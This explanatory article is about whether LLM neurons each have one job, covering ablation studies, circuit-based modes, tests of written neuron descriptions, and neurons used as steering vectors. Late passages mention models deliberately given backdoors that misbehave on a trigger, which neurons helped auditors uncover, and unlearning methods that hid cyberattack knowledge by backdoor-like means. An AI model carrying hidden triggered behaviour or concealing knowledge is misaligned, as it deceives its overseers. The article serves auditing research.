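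The ablation compares the strength of different neurons' activations on the same token, whereas a description usually covers a neuron's own strongest activations. If one neuron's activations reach 10 and another's reach only 0.5, an unremarkable activation of 2 in the first is still larger than the second's maximum. Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their influence at their own extremes, above the 97th percentile for positive activations and below the 3rd for negative ones. If that holds for most neurons, describing the extremes covers most of their influence.

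### Larger models need more neurons per token

All of these ablation results come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It capped the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token.

In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The last column of the table adjusts for differences in the range of model sizes between families.

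| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Total rise | Rise per doubling of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times | about 58% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times | about 49% |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times | about 35% |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times | about 18% |

The number therefore grows in every family, but more slowly than the model. Some of this growth may occur because a fixed percentage makes the test stricter for models with lower loss. A rise of 2.9% is 0.10 for a model with a loss of 3.5, but only 0.06 for a model with a loss of 2.0.

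The result is consistent with the claim that most neurons have one job. If larger models divide broad jobs into finer ones, as Cammarata found in image classifiers, we would expect more neurons to be active on each token. But the claim is of limited use for understanding a prediction, because nobody could understand one by reading 286,000 neuron descriptions, even if every description were perfect. Circuits for particular behaviours can be much smaller, such as the 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement.

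inneratom-ai also found that the 92.2% figure leaves out part of the model. Besides the experts that the router chooses, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert in each layer that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it intact. They kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%. Counting the shared expert, they kept about 18% of the active neurons, which implies that it has roughly 500 neurons:

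$$\frac{320 + 500}{4096 + 500} \approx 0.18.$$

When the researchers ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same limit, which is more than 7.8% but still a small share.

The router may also make neurons look more selective. Suppose a neuron would respond to both diseases and pastries, but the router sends its expert only medical text. The neuron then seems to respond only to diseases. To test this, inneratom-ai took two mixture-of-experts models and grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective within these groups as within the router's, so much of their selectivity in those two models came from sorting the tokens.

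The neuron's single job is still real, because a neuron that never receives text about pastries can't disturb the model's processing of pastries, and neither can ablating it. But the neurons of a dense model process every token, so they might be less specialized. The researchers haven't yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed. Cammarata reports that dense and mixture-of-experts models look roughly similar.

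### Sorting a neuron's firings by circuit

Passages that seem unrelated to a reader may lead a neuron to do the same thing in the model. Tigges and colleagues therefore define a neuron's jobs by the computations it takes part in, and treat the similarity of the passages as a secondary question. Their method has three steps:

1. For individual firings of a neuron, they trace which earlier neurons drive its activation and which later neurons use its output. Together these form a subcircuit.
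2. They use the subcircuit to work out what the neuron is doing on that occasion, which they call its computational function.
3. They cluster the subcircuits. Each cluster is a mode, a group of firings in which the neuron has a similar role.

One example is a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Suppose such a neuron fires on three passages. On the first two, earlier neurons for Denver and the Rocky Mountains activate it, and later neurons that promote "Colorado" use its output. On the third, neurons for storms activate it, and neurons that promote "tornado" use its output. The subcircuits for the first two passages share most of their neurons, so they would be sorted into one mode and the third into another.

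Tigges and colleagues report that most neurons have either a single mode or one mode that accounts for nearly all of their causal importance. When a neuron has several important modes, they are few enough to identify. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

A mode can matter little overall but a lot where it occurs. Suppose a neuron fires 1,000 times, 990 in its Colorado mode and ten in its tornado mode. Each Colorado firing lowers the loss by 0.1, and each tornado firing lowers it by 0.5. The Colorado mode provides about 95% of the total benefit, but the neuron matters five times as much on a passage about tornadoes as on one about Colorado. A researcher who described only the Colorado mode would therefore get the circuit for tornado passages wrong.

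The modes are also only as reliable as the circuits they are derived from. If the other neurons in a subcircuit also have several jobs, it is harder to say what a firing does. Noise in the tracing could also split one mode in two or merge two into one.

When a neuron has several modes, the rest of the model has to tell them apart, and two of the paper's case studies examine how. If the neuron's activation is the same in two modes, later layers must rely on which other neurons are active, so the meaning belongs to the combination. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Cammarata concedes that how much such combinations matter is still an open question.

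### Testing written descriptions

If a neuron has only a few roles, a short description should be enough to predict its behaviour. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them, then gave the descriptions to a separate judge model for several tests.

In the detection test, the judge reads a description of a neuron and a passage, then predicts whether the neuron fires on the passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the non-firing passages were random text. Random text makes the test fairly easy. Few random passages mention ships, so a judge who knew only that a *Titanic* neuron had "something to do with ships" would do well. Passages about other shipwrecks would be a harder test.

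An accuracy of 95% would also not be enough to find a neuron's firings in ordinary text. Suppose the neuron fires on one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time, both on passages where the neuron fires and on passages where it doesn't. In a million passages, the judge would correctly flag 950 of the 1,000 firings, but it would also flag about 50,000 passages where the neuron didn't fire. Only about 2% of the flagged passages would be real firings.

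The simulation test is more demanding. A model uses the description to estimate the neuron's activation on each token, in passages where the neuron is strongly active. The researchers then measure how much these estimates reduce the damage from ablating the neuron. The estimates removed 73% of the damage that could be repaired. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.10 and the best possible repair removed 0.08 of that, the estimates would remove about 0.058.

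This measures damage that the correlation between predicted and true activations can miss. A description might predict most activations well but fail on the few tokens where the neuron matters most, and the damage would remain. The 73% applies only to strong activations, so it doesn't show how well anyone can describe the weak ones.

In the third test, a model used the description to write new text that should activate the neuron. The neurons fired more strongly on this text than on anything in a sample of ten billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify something the neurons respond to, since text based on an accidental pattern in the sample would be unlikely to activate them so strongly. But a description can pass this test while leaving out a second job. If a neuron responds equally to cats and cars, a description that mentions only cats could still lead to text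 about cats that activates the neuron more than anything in the sample. Detection is a better test for this, because the neuron would also fire on passages about cars, which the description would fail to predict.

### Would the same neurons do other jobs on other text?

Researchers can see only those of a neuron's jobs that come up in the text they give the model. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the work of Tigges and colleagues but argues that its value depends on the prompts and documents behind it. Researchers study a model's mechanism partly to predict what the model will do in untried situations, and an explanation that works on familiar text may not help with that.

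The post proposes several kinds of text on which to repeat the tests:

- sequences with a newly invented pattern that the model must learn from the prompt itself, such as observations from a randomly generated environment
- random words strung together
- rare tokens that make models behave strangely
- system prompts and documents that describe how the model should behave, which later training may have given special emphasis
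- malicious prompts and attempts to get around a model's safety training.

A larger sample of text helps find a neuron's rare modes, but it can't reveal modes that appear only with kinds of prompt missing from the source. If a second mode appears on average once in every million tokens, a sample of a million tokens has about a 37% chance of missing it, while a sample of ten billion would almost certainly include it thousands of times.

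Newly invented patterns are perhaps the most important case. A *Titanic* neuron can always respond to the same subject because the *Titanic* is the same in every document. But when a prompt defines its own rules, the model has to represent something that didn't exist during training. It might use neurons that always have the same general role, such as detecting a repeated item, or it might combine many neurons in a way that descriptions of the individual neurons wouldn't capture. These tests could show which it does.

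testingthewaters also suggests a simple standard, which is whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Knowing that a Colorado neuron is active adds little when the prompt mentions Denver. A description would be more useful if it revealed something that the prompt doesn't, such as a concept the model has inferred but not yet mentioned.

### What a neuron writes

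An apparently polysemantic neuron can be much simpler to explain by its effect on the model's output than by what activates it. Shone and Dunlap give the example of neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is active both when the model names the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to produce "John".

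An existing automated description, based on what activates the neuron, doesn't mention John. The sign of the activation also makes the neuron's role harder to identify. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so in practice it subtracts its output vector $w$ from the residual stream. This means that $-w$ promotes "John", and someone who looked up the words that $w$ promotes would find words that the neuron suppresses.

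Shone and Dunlap use the J-lens to interpret output vectors. The simplest way to interpret one is to take its dot product with the vector the model uses to score each token. If $-w$ has a dot product of 3 with the vector for "John" and close to zero with those for "password" and "Gospel", then the neuron directly promotes "John" but not the other two. This simple method ignores what later layers do with the output vector.

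Researchers estimated how common polysemantic outputs are by checking how often a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once. This happened in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

The 1% covers only neurons that promote unrelated concepts at once. A neuron always writes along the same line, so it can write "John" in one context and an unrelated word in another only if its sign changes or the same vector promotes both. The 1% excludes the first case, in which a neuron promotes one concept when positive and another when negative. It also excludes a neuron that responds to ten unrelated subjects but writes the same concept each time.

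Some neuron outputs are also hard to express in words. A neuron might mark the end of a clause, or affect which tokens a later attention head attends to. A method that interprets output vectors through words could find one clear concept in a vector and miss another that no word expresses, so the true share of mixed outputs might be higher than the measured share.

Ablating the John neuron could still affect both facts, but because they use the same output, the neuron is better understood as a shared part with one function than as a mixture of two features. The method of Tigges and colleagues might still assign it two modes, since different earlier neurons presumably drive it in the two cases. That would depend on how much weight the clustering gives to a neuron's inputs relative to its outputs.

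Shone and Dunlap also tested whether the meaning of a neuron's output changes from layer to layer. Outputs they moved to other layers kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which makes it easier to compare neurons in different layers.

It usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, which confirms that models spread each fact over many neurons. These neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a list of them would be long but readable, unlike a list of neurons with no clear meaning.

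### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

If a neuron detects one thing and writes one thing, it should also be useful for steering, which means adding a vector to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. A neuron already adds a vector to the residual stream whenever the context activates it, and Shone and Dunlap call it a "context-gated steering vector" in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026).

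Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on automated descriptions, J-lens results and the passages that activate each neuron most. Using these neurons required no further training or labelled examples.

The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors.

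The steering result is the stronger evidence for simple outputs. If a neuron's output vector also carried something unrelated, adding a lot of it should have side effects that a trained vector could avoid. The detection result is more mixed. The chosen neurons beat a keyword search, which suggests that they respond to more than particular words. But trained classifiers beat the neurons, which could mean that useful information is spread over several neurons, or just that the labelled examples show the classifier exactly what counts as harmful.

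Neither result is much evidence about a typical neuron, because a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons may contain a few excellent detectors even if most of its neurons are hard to interpret.

Shone and Dunlap also compared neurons before and after finetuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular purpose. They studied models that researchers had deliberately given hidden flaws, such as a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. They found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had, and that neurons helped an auditor discover the hidden behaviours. This bears on stability, because a description of a neuron in the original model would lose its value if finetuning gave the neuron a new job.

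The last case study tests "unlearning" methods, which aim to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Studying the neurons helped to show that they hid it through mechanisms that resemble backdoors.

### Who decides what counts as one job?

Some disagreements about neurons are really about how to divide up concepts. Cammarata's figures depend on whether the judge treats closely related idioms in two languages as one concept or two. Tigges and colleagues also say that calling a neuron polysemantic can depend on what the researcher counts as a single concept.

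*NeuronScope* (2026) instead starts by dividing a neuron's activations into clusters by meaning. AI agents then write and repeatedly improve a separate explanation for each cluster. The paper evaluates the method on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. In one example, a neuron has one cluster for causes and another for the use of prepositions.

That neuron might well have two jobs. But a preposition such as "from" can express both a cause ("died from") and a place ("came from"), so a neuron that responded to both uses might have a single, slightly broader job. Searching for several meanings will tend to turn up several, though a judge looking for one common theme in the same neuron may also find one.

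The tools can also make a neuron appear to do jobs it doesn't do. Cammarata's team had a tool that reported unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron, but often the neuron was detecting that "boat" was about to come next. The tool missed this because it used only the text before each activation. Cammarata says this kind of error explains almost all the "unrelated jobs" his team examined closely. The opposite error is also possible, since a judge who sees only the strongest activations may overlook a real second job.

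Researchers could reduce the dependence on the judge by fixing the rules before looking at any neurons and having several judges label the same passages without knowing which neuron, or random combination of neurons, each passage came from. If individual neurons received a single label much more often than random combinations did, lenient judging couldn't explain the difference. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

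Other researchers have mostly questioned how much the estimate would matter even if it were right. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on transcoders, disputes Cammarata's claim. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Nanda called the work interesting but said it doesn't significantly change the big picture of interpretability. Potts said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier, and Hilton said it gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Cammarata agrees that some people have taken his claims too far.

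These replies are compatible with most neurons having one main job. Arora and colleagues had already shown that neurons can form circuits as small as those made of learned features, and clear descriptions of neurons would make such circuits easier to interpret. But to explain a behaviour, researchers would still have to work out how thousands of neurons act together on a prompt, including any meanings that exist only in combinations of neurons.
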